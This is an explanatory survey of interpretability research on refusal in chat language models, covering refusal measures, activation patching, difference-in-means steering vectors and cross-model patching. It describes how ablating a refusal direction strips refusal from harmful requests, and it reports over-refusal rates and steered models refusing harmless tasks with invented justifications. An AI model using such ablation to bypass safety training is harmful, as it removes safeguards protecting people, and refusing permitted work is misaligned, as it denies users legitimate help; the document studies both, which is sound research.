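# Activation patching and activation steering in the study of refusal in chat language models

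## Base models, chat models and refusal

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. For example, it will write a soup recipe when asked, but will normally say it can't help with a burglary. To find out what inside the model produces refusal, researchers change the numbers the model computes while it generates a reply, then check whether it refuses more or less often. The two main methods are activation patching and activation steering, and both usually act on a part of the model called the residual stream.

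### How a transformer generates text

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one long vector of numbers for each token position. At the start this vector depends on the token alone. It then passes through a stack of layers: 32 in Llama-3 8B and 80 in Llama-3 70B, two models whose weights Meta has published. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ in two steps, which combine into one formula:

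$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ stands for the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after the attention output is added. The formula omits details such as normalisation.

This running sum is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits the term to Elhage and colleagues (2021) and says it reflects the fact that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Components in different layers and positions can communicate only through the stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Changing the stream at one layer and position therefore changes what every later component reads from that position. A model's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes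 there for a given input.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At each position, attention reads only from that position and earlier ones, so an activation can't depend on later tokens. An edit to an activation in the prompt can affect the whole reply, because later positions keep reading from it.

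### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because its training text contains documents of both kinds. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on pairs of instructions and responses and learns to imitate the responses. If some of the pairs match a harmful request with a polite refusal, it learns to imitate the refusals too. Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one of them labelled as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are two such methods.

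How much refusal a model ends up with depends heavily on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same three base models by SFT, by SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by ORPO, with matched settings and closely related data. They then measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

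| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT made all three models refuse at least a third of these harmless prompts. The base models' true refusal rates may be higher than the base column shows, because Nguyen and colleagues counted these refusals by looking for set phrases that base models have not been post-trained to use. Even by this count, the Qwen base model refused about one in six prompts without having been post-trained to refuse.

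A chat model reads a conversation as a single string of tokens, and a chat template marks off the turns. The template places the user's request between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. The tokens between the request and the first token of the reply are the prompt-end tokens (Arditi and colleagues call them post-instruction tokens). They vary between model families. In Llama-3 they are an end-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" between two header markers, and a blank line. Qwen3-8B also has an empty thinking block when the user turns off its reasoning mode.

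Researchers favor these tokens because they are the same for every request. If their activations differ between a harmful and a harmless request, the difference must come from the request, through attention. These tokens also immediately follow the complete request, and the model predicts the first token of the reply at the last of them.

### Refusal and its three measures

A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the request asks for. Refusals that open with an apology are easy to identify, but many cases are less clear, and researchers have to decide how to classify them. Under the criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply that only deflects counts as a refusal, and so does one that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the actionable details. A clarifying question about a vague, harmless request counts as ambiguous. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese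 models that respond to politically sensitive prompts by changing the subject or omitting information, without apologizing, and sorts refusals into twelve categories.

**First-token log-odds.** The cheapest measure doesn't require the model to write a reply at all. Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few tokens, such as "I" (for "I cannot") or "As" (for "As an AI"). Arditi and colleagues add up the probability of those tokens at the end of the prompt, call the sum $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and take its log-odds:

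$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A score of 0 means even odds. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, and 0.95 corresponds to a score of about 2.9. Log-odds suit experiments on activations better than raw probabilities. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

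The measure errs when a reply opens with a refusal token and then complies. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, counted how often this happens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. In Qwen3-8B, the tokens "I" and "As" together opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies. Refusals were rare in the sample, however. Qwen3-8B produced 375 refusals and 28,969 other replies, so the percentages imply that roughly four in ten of its replies with a refusal opening were not refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is about 13%.

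The score also depends on the format of the request. When a prompt demanded a multiple-choice answer, Llama-3.1-8B almost never produced the refusal token, even on questions it mostly refused in open form. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C*, an earlier study of survey questions, that Llama2-7b-Chat's written answer differed from the option with the highest first-token probability in over 60% of cases, partly because some written answers were refusals.

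**Set phrases.** A second method searches the finished reply for expressions like "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve and accept a match anywhere in the text. The main error is missing refusals that use different wording. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a similar list with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list matched, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. The method can also mistake a reply that apologises and then complies for a refusal.

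The third option is to have another model, a **judge model**, read the reply. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes classifiers trained to detect refusals from general language models given written instructions. Training makes a large difference. On *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, a judge fine-tuned on human labels reached 83.8% agreement with people, compared with 37.4% for keyword matching and 40.8% for Llama Guard 2, a general safety classifier from Meta.

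A safety classifier assesses whether a reply is harmful rather than whether it is a refusal, and the topic can mislead it. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 replies that human annotators had called safe, and all 43 opened with a clear refusal before discussing the subject harmlessly. Judges also disagree with one another. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different vendors had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.65 on refusal. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) were unanimous on only about 22% of replies, but the replies came from fifteen benchmarks that included knowledge tests, so this figure is less informative about refusal in particular.

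It therefore makes sense to combine measures. Arditi and colleagues use first-token log-odds to screen prompts and quickly compare many candidate interventions, then generate full replies and score them with both the phrase list and Llama Guard 2. The two scores sometimes disagree because a reply contains neither a listed refusal phrase nor harmful content. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

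### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations recorded in another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the landmark. To study refusal, one would copy activations from a run on a request that the model refuses into a run on a harmless request. The two runs can also come from different models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. The patch carries over every difference between the runs at the chosen place, so the choice of prompts determines what the result means.

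Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations during generation. If $h$ is the original activation, the model continues with $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering needs no matching second run, because the researcher computes $v$ beforehand, usually from average activations over many harmful and many harmless requests, and can add it on any prompt. Arditi and colleagues added such a vector while asking Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga. The model replied that it was unable to provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

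Patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, and some authors use "patching" for steering too. The subtitle of *Safety Direction Adapter*, a method built on a safety direction, uses the term "safety patch", where "patch" probably means a software fix. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded in another run, whereas steering adds a vector to the activation that is already there.

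### What an intervention can show

It is easy to train a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using a model's activations, but this establishes only a correlation. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, including vocabulary and topic, and the classifier may well rely on a difference that no later part of the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction causally disconnected if it separates the prompts but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. An intervention keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the activation, so if the model starts to refuse, the edit caused it.

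This is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the edit caused the refusal in the edited model. The unedited model may produce refusals through a different mechanism. The same 2023 paper shows that a patch along a chosen subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, includes a related warning that patches can push activations outside the range a model normally produces.

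Inserting an activation and getting refusal shows that the activation is sufficient for refusal, while removing it and losing refusal shows that it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose either of two components, A or B, can trigger refusal by itself. Copying A's activation from a refused request into a harmless one makes the model refuse, so A is sufficient. Removing A from the refused request doesn't stop the refusal, because B still triggers it, so A isn't necessary. If refusal requires both A and B, copying A alone has no effect, but removing A alone stops the refusal, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

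Real models contain backups like B. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components compensated for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so a removal test can make an important component look minor. In a test of sufficiency, a patch in a late layer carries along everything that earlier layers computed in the source run, so it may restore refusal without showing where it arose.

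Arditi and colleagues found that adding a single direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, while preventing the models from expressing that direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal across 13 chat models, but allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

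### The disputed questions

Where does refusal come from? A base model might already contain most of the mechanism, so that post-training only has to connect it to the assistant's replies, or post-training might build something new. The results of Nguyen and colleagues offer something to both camps. Every method they tried turned the refusal direction away from that of the base model. Yet in nearly all their trained models, patching already had a positive effect on refusal at the first layer, which they take as a sign that notions of harm date from pre-training. (That sign may be weak, since a patch so early might do little more than swap one request for the other.)

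Researchers also disagree about how many directions carry refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that one per model was enough in their tests. Later studies, several of which Nguyen and colleagues review, separate recognising harm from refusing, or trace safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads.

Refusal could be determined at the tokens of the request, at the prompt-end tokens or in the first words of the reply, and in middle or late layers. When Epifantsev and colleagues read out the next-token probabilities implied by each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually from about layer 11 to about layer 25, so there may be no single layer that determines refusal.

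## How a refusal direction is computed and added during generation

Most experiments on these disputed questions use the same kind of vector. Arditi and colleagues subtract a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, use a second set of prompts to choose the best of the resulting vectors, and add it to the residual stream as the model generates text. Earlier researchers had used differences between averages to study truth, sentiment and refusal, but later work on refusal mostly follows the method of Arditi and colleagues, often with the same number of prompts.

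### From two sets of prompts to a vector

The harmful set contains 128 requests from three public collections, on subjects such as break-ins, phishing and cheating on exams. The harmless set contains 128 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks like describing two benefits of going to college or rewriting a sentence in the negative. Each set also has 32 separate validation prompts.

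Arditi and colleagues put each request into the model's chat template, run the model, and record the residual stream at every prompt-end token in every layer. The model doesn't have to write a reply. For layer $l$ and prompt-end position $i$, the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

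where $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$. Llama-3 8B has 5 prompt-end tokens and 32 layers, so it yields 160 candidate vectors.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two harmless ones give (1,1) and (1,3). The harmful average is (4,2), the harmless average is (1,2), and the difference is (3,0). The second number varies from 1 to 3 in both sets, so it cancels out. With averages over 128 requests, the subtraction likewise cancels anything that varies in the same way within both sets. Every systematic difference between the sets remains in the vector, which is the main reason it is hard to interpret.

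### Choosing one candidate

Arditi and colleagues rank the candidates by how well removing each one suppresses refusal on the harmful validation prompts. They discard any candidate that fails to induce refusal when added on the harmless prompts, or whose removal noticeably changes the model's predictions on them. They also exclude the last fifth of the layers, because a direction so close to the output might encode little more than the word "I" at the start of a refusal. The selected vector came from the last prompt-end token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier one in the other four. Its layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (Qwen 72B).

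Other papers have changed this step. Arditi and colleagues count a vector as inducing refusal if it raises the average first-token log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above 0 (even odds). *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps the threshold of 0 but describes the score as a refusal rate, so a single refusal among the 32 prompts would be enough. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind, takes activations only at the last token, and fixes three layers in advance by relative depth instead of choosing among candidate vectors.

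*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) objects to choosing a refusal direction by the first token of the model's response. The researcher has to know beforehand how the model opens its refusals, and the score misses refusals that open differently, such as "Here's why I cannot help". The paper instead compares activations, without using the output. It favors the candidate that, when added on harmless prompts, makes the activations most similar to those on harmful prompts, and that also does well at making activations on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. The paper reports that steering works about as well as with the original selection method. However, because the method never checks whether the model refuses, it rewards any resemblance to harmful prompts, including a resemblance in topic.

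### Adding the vector, and how much of it

During generation, the researcher adds the selected vector $r$ to an activation $x$ in the chosen layer, at strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Arditi and colleagues induce refusal with $\alpha = 1$. In the example, this moves the average harmless activation from (1,2) to (4,2), the harmful average. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it halfway, to (2.5,2). Setting $\alpha = 2$ moves it to (7,2), which is further out than either of the harmful activations used to compute the average, and the model may never have processed a similar activation.

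So a strength of 1 has a natural meaning only while the vector keeps its original length. Many researchers first rescale the vector to length 1. The vector in the example then becomes (1,0), and it takes a strength of 3 to make the same move. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, use rescaled vectors and try whole-number strengths up to 8 on harmless prompts. These can't be compared with the strength of 1 used by Arditi and colleagues without knowing the vectors' original lengths. Even within one model, a strength that suits one layer may be wrong for another, because the residual stream generally grows from layer to layer, as Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

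The choice of steering strength also limits what a researcher can learn. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) raised the strength of several refusal-related vectors step by step. Refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal rose together for all of them, but some vectors saturated at much lower strengths than others. At the highest strengths their effects looked nearly identical, so an experiment at a single high strength would have missed the differences.

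*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes another weakness of plain addition, which is that it ignores how strongly the activation already points towards refusal. Adding (3,0) to the harmful activation (3,1) gives (6,1), whose first component is well past the harmful average of 4. The alternative is to set the component along the direction to a fixed value. Arditi and colleagues did this in an April 2024 post that previewed their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. For harmless prompts, they set the component to its average on harmful prompts. In the example, (1,3) and (2,3) would both become (4,3). The published paper went back to adding the whole vector.

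### Which layer and which tokens

Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer they took it from, which is enough because every later layer receives the shifted activation. Vectors can also work at other layers. When Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 and added them elsewhere, some earlier layers gave even better results than layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

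Researchers differ more over which token positions to steer. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every position in both the prompt and the reply, and *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does the same. Panickssery and colleagues add it only after the user's prompt. Bodin and colleagues add it at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly starts where the answer begins.

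What the experiment tests depends on where the researcher adds the vector. If the researcher adds it to the tokens of the request, later positions attend to altered representations of the request, and the model may refuse a question about yoga because it now processes the question as dangerous. If the researcher adds it only at the last prompt token, where the model predicts its first word, the earlier representations stay intact and any refusal later in the reply must follow from that one change. Steering every generated token is a stronger intervention because the vector keeps acting at each new position, so a reply that opened normally can still turn into a refusal halfway through. Such a refusal is weak evidence about which positions determine refusal in the unsteered model, since the vector may have acted at hundreds of positions that normally play no part in it.

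Steering also reduces text quality. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that steering at every position after the prompt limits the usable strength, and suggest that steering at fewer, better-chosen positions would allow a higher strength.

### Adding a chat model's vector to its base model

The formula also works with two models. The researcher computes $r$ in the chat model (the source model), runs the base model (the receiving model) on a request, and adds $\alpha r$ to its residual stream at the same layer. Panickssery and colleagues did the reverse with Llama 2. They added vectors from the base model to the chat model, and the chat model's behaviour still changed.

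The sum is defined only if the two residual streams have the same width, meaning the same number of entries per token. Post-training normally changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so a base model and its chat model meet this condition, and their layers correspond one to one.

A direction computed in one model can mean something different in another model of the same width, because the entries have no fixed meaning. Training starts from random weights, and which direction comes to represent which information depends largely on chance. Suppose an unrelated model stores in its second number what the model in the example stores in its first. Adding (3,0) would still be possible, but it would change the wrong information. A chat model, by contrast, starts post-training with the base model's weights, so if post-training changes them only moderately, a direction should mean roughly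 the same in both models. How far this holds has to be tested, which makes a failed transfer ambiguous. The base model may lack the mechanism that turns the direction into refusal, or post-training may have moved the direction.

A strength of 1 may not have the same effect in the base model as in the chat model. If the base model's average harmless activation is (0,2) instead of (1,2), adding (3,0) gives (3,2), which falls short of the chat model's harmful average. The prompt format is also a problem. The base model was not post-trained on the chat template, so the template is unfamiliar text to it, but leaving the template out removes the prompt-end tokens that would be steered. When Arditi and colleagues compared activations in the two kinds of model, they ended each request with a newline and read the activations at the newline.

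### The main experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To measure induced refusal, they gave each model 100 harmless Alpaca instructions not used to compute or choose the vector. The models typically answered these instructions without steering and refused them with it. In the removal test, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

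The paper shows the rates of induced refusal only in a bar chart, but it lists the first-token scores from the selection step, averaged over the harmless validation prompts. With the vector added, the median model scored about 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 88% for a refusal opening. Llama-3 8B scored 7.7, which is near certainty, while Llama-3 70B scored 0.13, which is barely above 50%. The selection rule discarded every vector with a score below 0, so all 13 scores had to be positive, and the 100 fresh prompts are the better test. The experiment establishes that a vector with these effects exists in each model. Arditi and colleagues likewise call the paper an existence proof and say their way of finding the direction is probably not the best one.

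The researchers weren't surprised that adding the vector worked. The preview post says that earlier research implied it would, and cites a 2023 experiment in which adding a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B, another chat model, raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

A model steered with a refusal direction can give strange reasons for refusing harmless requests. When asked for a list of present continuous verbs, the steered Gemma 7B replied that providing one would be "illegal and unethical". It also refused to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, saying that such algorithms could be used for malicious purposes. The vector may make the model treat the request as harmful, which then leads it to refuse. But the refusals that chat models learn from often include such justifications, so a vector that only triggered refusal might produce the same text.

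### Topic and refusal change together

The method's main weakness is that harmful and harmless requests differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses them. In the examples, the harmful requests are about crime and the harmless ones are about grammar, sleep and college. Arditi and colleagues tie topic to refusal even more closely in their validation and test sets, where they drop harmful prompts that score below 0 for refusal and harmless ones that score above 0. The model therefore tends to refuse every harmful prompt that remains and answer every harmless one.

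Suppose the first number in the example averages 1 for harmless requests that the model answers, 3 for harmful requests that it answers, and 4 for harmful requests that it refuses. The difference between the first and last groups is 3, of which 2 comes from the harmful content and 1 from the refusal, but those two groups' averages alone aren't enough to work out that split.

Reading activations from the tokens at the end of the prompt helps somewhat because, as Siu and colleagues note, these activations contain less of the request's content. But attention still carries information about the topic into them.

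*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computes one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and adds each separately to the model's activations on harmless instructions. Either direction can make the model refuse, although the refusal direction generally does so more often. A vector that passes the test of Arditi and colleagues by inducing refusal could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

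To hold harmfulness constant, *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, and takes the difference in mean activations at the last token of the chat template. In the example, this would isolate the difference of 1 between the last two groups. However, the harmful prompts that a model answers are probably milder or vaguer, or concern subjects that post-training covered less well, so severity and topic can still affect the difference. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful also leaves few prompts for the second average.

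The choice of prompts affects how well the vector works. Bodin and colleagues computed seven vectors in the same way, each from 128 refused and 128 answered examples in a different safety dataset. They measured how often each vector, at some strength, could turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal, and averaged the two rates. The scores ran from 0.73 to 0.99 in Tülu-3-8B, a chat model with public training data, and from 0.67 to 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bodin and colleagues conclude that data from Tülu's own post-training makes stronger vectors, which was true on average, though one outside dataset beat two of the three from Tülu's training. Those three also had the higher average in the Llama model, which as far as anyone knows never trained on them, so their advantage may come more from the quality of the data than from the model having trained on it.

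### Vectors from paired replies

Panickssery and colleagues keep the topic out of the refusal direction by using each question twice. Their refusal dataset, written by GPT-4, consists of multiple-choice questions with one option that refuses and one that complies. They append the refusing option's letter to one copy of the question and the complying option's letter to the other, take the difference between the activations at the two letters, and average the differences over all pairs. Since the two copies differ by a single token, the topic cancels within each pair.

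The difference between the paired activations still includes the effect of the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by whether the token was "A" or "B". Separation by behaviour emerged only about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat it appeared suddenly at layer 10. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises which letter stands for which option so that the letter's effect averages out. The split has to be close to even, because if "A" is the refusing option in 60% of pairs, the average still contains a fifth of the full difference between the two letters (0.6 minus 0.4).

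The larger problem is that choosing a letter is a different task from writing a reply. In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering at a strength of 1 raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86. But in the 7B model's free-form answers, the same strength left GPT-4's refusal rating unchanged at 4.62 out of 10. Arditi and colleagues cite this failure in longer text as a difference from their own method.

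A researcher can also use full replies instead of letters. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) joins requests to refusing and affirming replies and contrasts the resulting texts. If each request appears with both kinds of reply, its topic cancels out, but differences in the replies' style and wording remain, and refusals are worded very uniformly. The activations also come from a model reading an existing refusal rather than one about to produce its own. Panickssery and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this changes the vector, though with their letter-based version. When they compared that vector with the activations at each token of a refusal, the activations at "I cannot help" pointed along it, while those at the words describing the forbidden act, hacking into a friend's Instagram account, pointed the opposite way. If the vector represented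 harmful content, the activations at the words describing the hacking should have pointed along it.

### Vectors from probes and from training

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a request is harmful from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Its weights form a vector, so a researcher could steer with them. But the weights are fitted to separate the two sets as cleanly as possible, which is a different goal from moving one set onto the other. For the four activations in the example, linear discriminant analysis, a standard method of fitting such a classifier, gives the direction (2,−1). This direction uses the second number, even though its average is the same in both sets, because the two numbers rise together in the harmful set and subtracting one from the other reduces the spread. Adding enough of this direction to (1,2) to raise its first number to 4 gives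 (4,0.5), whose second number is lower than in any of the four original activations.

A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests is also fully subject to the topic confound. Perhaps for these reasons, some researchers use probes only to locate information. Panickssery and colleagues describe a 2023 method for increasing truthfulness that uses probes to find the relevant attention heads, then shifts those heads' activations along the difference in means.

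The remaining option is to train the vector. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the vector until adding it produces the desired replies. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) trained two kinds of refusal vector, one by next-token prediction on example replies and one by preference training on contrasting replies. They compared both with the difference-in-means vector at the same layer, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another (1 means the same direction, and unrelated vectors in so many dimensions score close to 0). Yet they acted through largely the same parts of the model, as the sets of connections that carried most of each vector's effect overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others,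 whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than a tenth.

This makes the choice of method seem less important than the low similarities suggest, at least for vectors added in the same layer, but the confounds remain. Training favours any vector that produces the target text, so a trained vector can encode the wording of the example refusals or cause refusal through a mechanism that the unsteered model never uses.

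## How activations are copied from one model into another during generation

In cross-model patching, the researcher gives the same input to two models, records activations in the source model and writes them over the corresponding activations in the receiving model. If a chat model refuses a request and its base model answers it, copying activations from the chat model into the base model tests whether those activations are enough to make the base model refuse. This method preserves details specific to the request, which a difference-in-means vector averages out. It also avoids including differences in topic between the two sets of requests used to compute such a vector.

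*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a task unrelated to refusal. Llama-7B, a base model, read a description of seven boxes, each holding one object, and then had to name the object in one of them. It was right 66% of the time, and two versions with further training on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the base model and an arithmetic-trained model on the same problem and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the arithmetic-trained model into the base model. An attention block contains several heads, each of which picks out different information from the text so far. Copying only the outputs of the heads that look up the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic-trained model.

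Both runs use the same input, so the input's topic can't explain a change in behaviour. But the models differ in everything that post-training changed, including tone, formatting and the tendency to answer questions at all, and a broad patch transfers all of these differences. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing two models that differ less. An SFT model and the DPO model trained from it both follow instructions, so if the preference data are about avoiding harm, most of the differences between the two models should also be about avoiding harm.

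### The recovered share

A patch rarely turns one model's behaviour completely into the other's, so researchers measure how much of the gap it closes. If $F$ is a refusal score, then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{receiving}}}{F_{\text{source}} - F_{\text{receiving}}}$$

Suppose a request gets refusal log-odds of 6 in the chat model and −2 in the base model, and the base model scores 4 after the patch. The gap between the models is 8 and the patch moved the score by 6, so the recovered share is 0.75. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means the receiving model scores the same as the source model. The share exceeds 1 if the patched model refuses more strongly than the source, and is negative if the patch made refusal less likely.

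The result depends on the scale. Converted into probabilities, the same three scores are 99.8% for the chat model, 11.9% for the base model and 98.2% for the patched model, which gives a share of 0.98. On this scale the patch seems to close nearly all of the gap between the base and chat models, because probabilities compress the differences between near-certain refusals. A share computed from log-odds therefore can't be compared with one computed from refusal rates.

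The share also becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If both models readily answer a request, with scores of −1.9 and −2.0, a patch that moves the receiving model from −2.0 to −1.7 has a recovered share of 3, although it changed almost nothing. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) patch between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They compute the share for each input and then average the shares, so a few inputs with tiny gaps could dominate the result. Dividing the average change by the average gap is safer. Nguyen and colleagues use a version of the recovered share within one model, for patches between a harmful and a harmless prompt.

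### Why a long reply needs a loop

If the researcher scores only the first token, one patched run is enough. But a reply can open like a refusal and then comply, and the model must generate the whole reply before the researcher can judge it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports that attribution patching, a way of finding the components that matter for an output, works well for single-token outputs but struggles with refusal, which extends over many tokens.

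If only the prompt's activations are patched, the receiving model processes each new token without patching and might return to its usual behaviour after a few words. Recording the source model's activations while it writes its own reply doesn't solve this, because once the two replies differ by one word, the source's activations at a given position belong to a different text.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, solve this with a loop that they call dynamic activation patching:

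1. Run the source model on the request and the reply so far, and store the chosen activations.
2. Run the receiving model on exactly the same text, with the stored activations in place of its own.
3. Take the next token from the receiving model's output and append it to the text.
4. Repeat until the reply is complete.

For example, if the prompt is a request for help with a burglary, both models first process only the request, and the patched receiving model might produce "I". Both then process the request followed by "I", and the receiving model might produce "cannot". The source model supplies activations but never generates any of the reply's tokens. Both models process the same text, so the two runs always match position by position.

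If the receiving model opens with "Sure" despite the patch, the source model must process an opening it would probably never have chosen, and its activations on that opening may be unusual. The loop is also slow because each token requires one run of each model, so a 128-token reply takes 256 runs. Because the patch acts at every step, a successful result isn't enough to identify which tokens mattered. The same is true of a steering vector added throughout the reply.

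### Choosing the activations to copy

Chen and colleagues copy the activations of individual neurons in the MLPs. An MLP computes one number, the activation, for each of its neurons from the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, each layer's MLP has 11,008 neurons. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by a vector that belongs to that neuron, then adds the results to the residual stream.

With 32 layers, Llama-2-7B has 352,256 such neurons, far too many to try every combination. Chen and colleagues rank them by how much their activations differ between the SFT model and the DPO model. For neuron $i$, the change score is

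$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\sum_{j}\left(a_i^{\text{SFT}}(w,j) - a_i^{\text{DPO}}(w,j)\right)^2}$$

where $a_i(w,j)$ is the neuron's activation at the position from which the model predicts the $j$-th token of the reply to prompt $w$, and $N$ is the total number of reply tokens. The SFT model writes the replies and both models read them, so the comparison uses identical text.

If a neuron's activation differs by 0.1 at one token and by 0.7 at the next, the squares average 0.25 and the score is the square root, 0.5. Squaring prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling. A neuron that rises by 0.5 at one token and falls by 0.5 at another also scores 0.5, although its average change is zero.

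Chen and colleagues computed the scores from replies to 200 prompts in a dataset about avoiding harm, which gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. Most neurons barely changed. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 scored above 0.1, and the 20,000th-ranked neuron scored around 0.035. Chen and colleagues also ranked neurons by their activations on the prompt instead of the reply, but the results were less stable.

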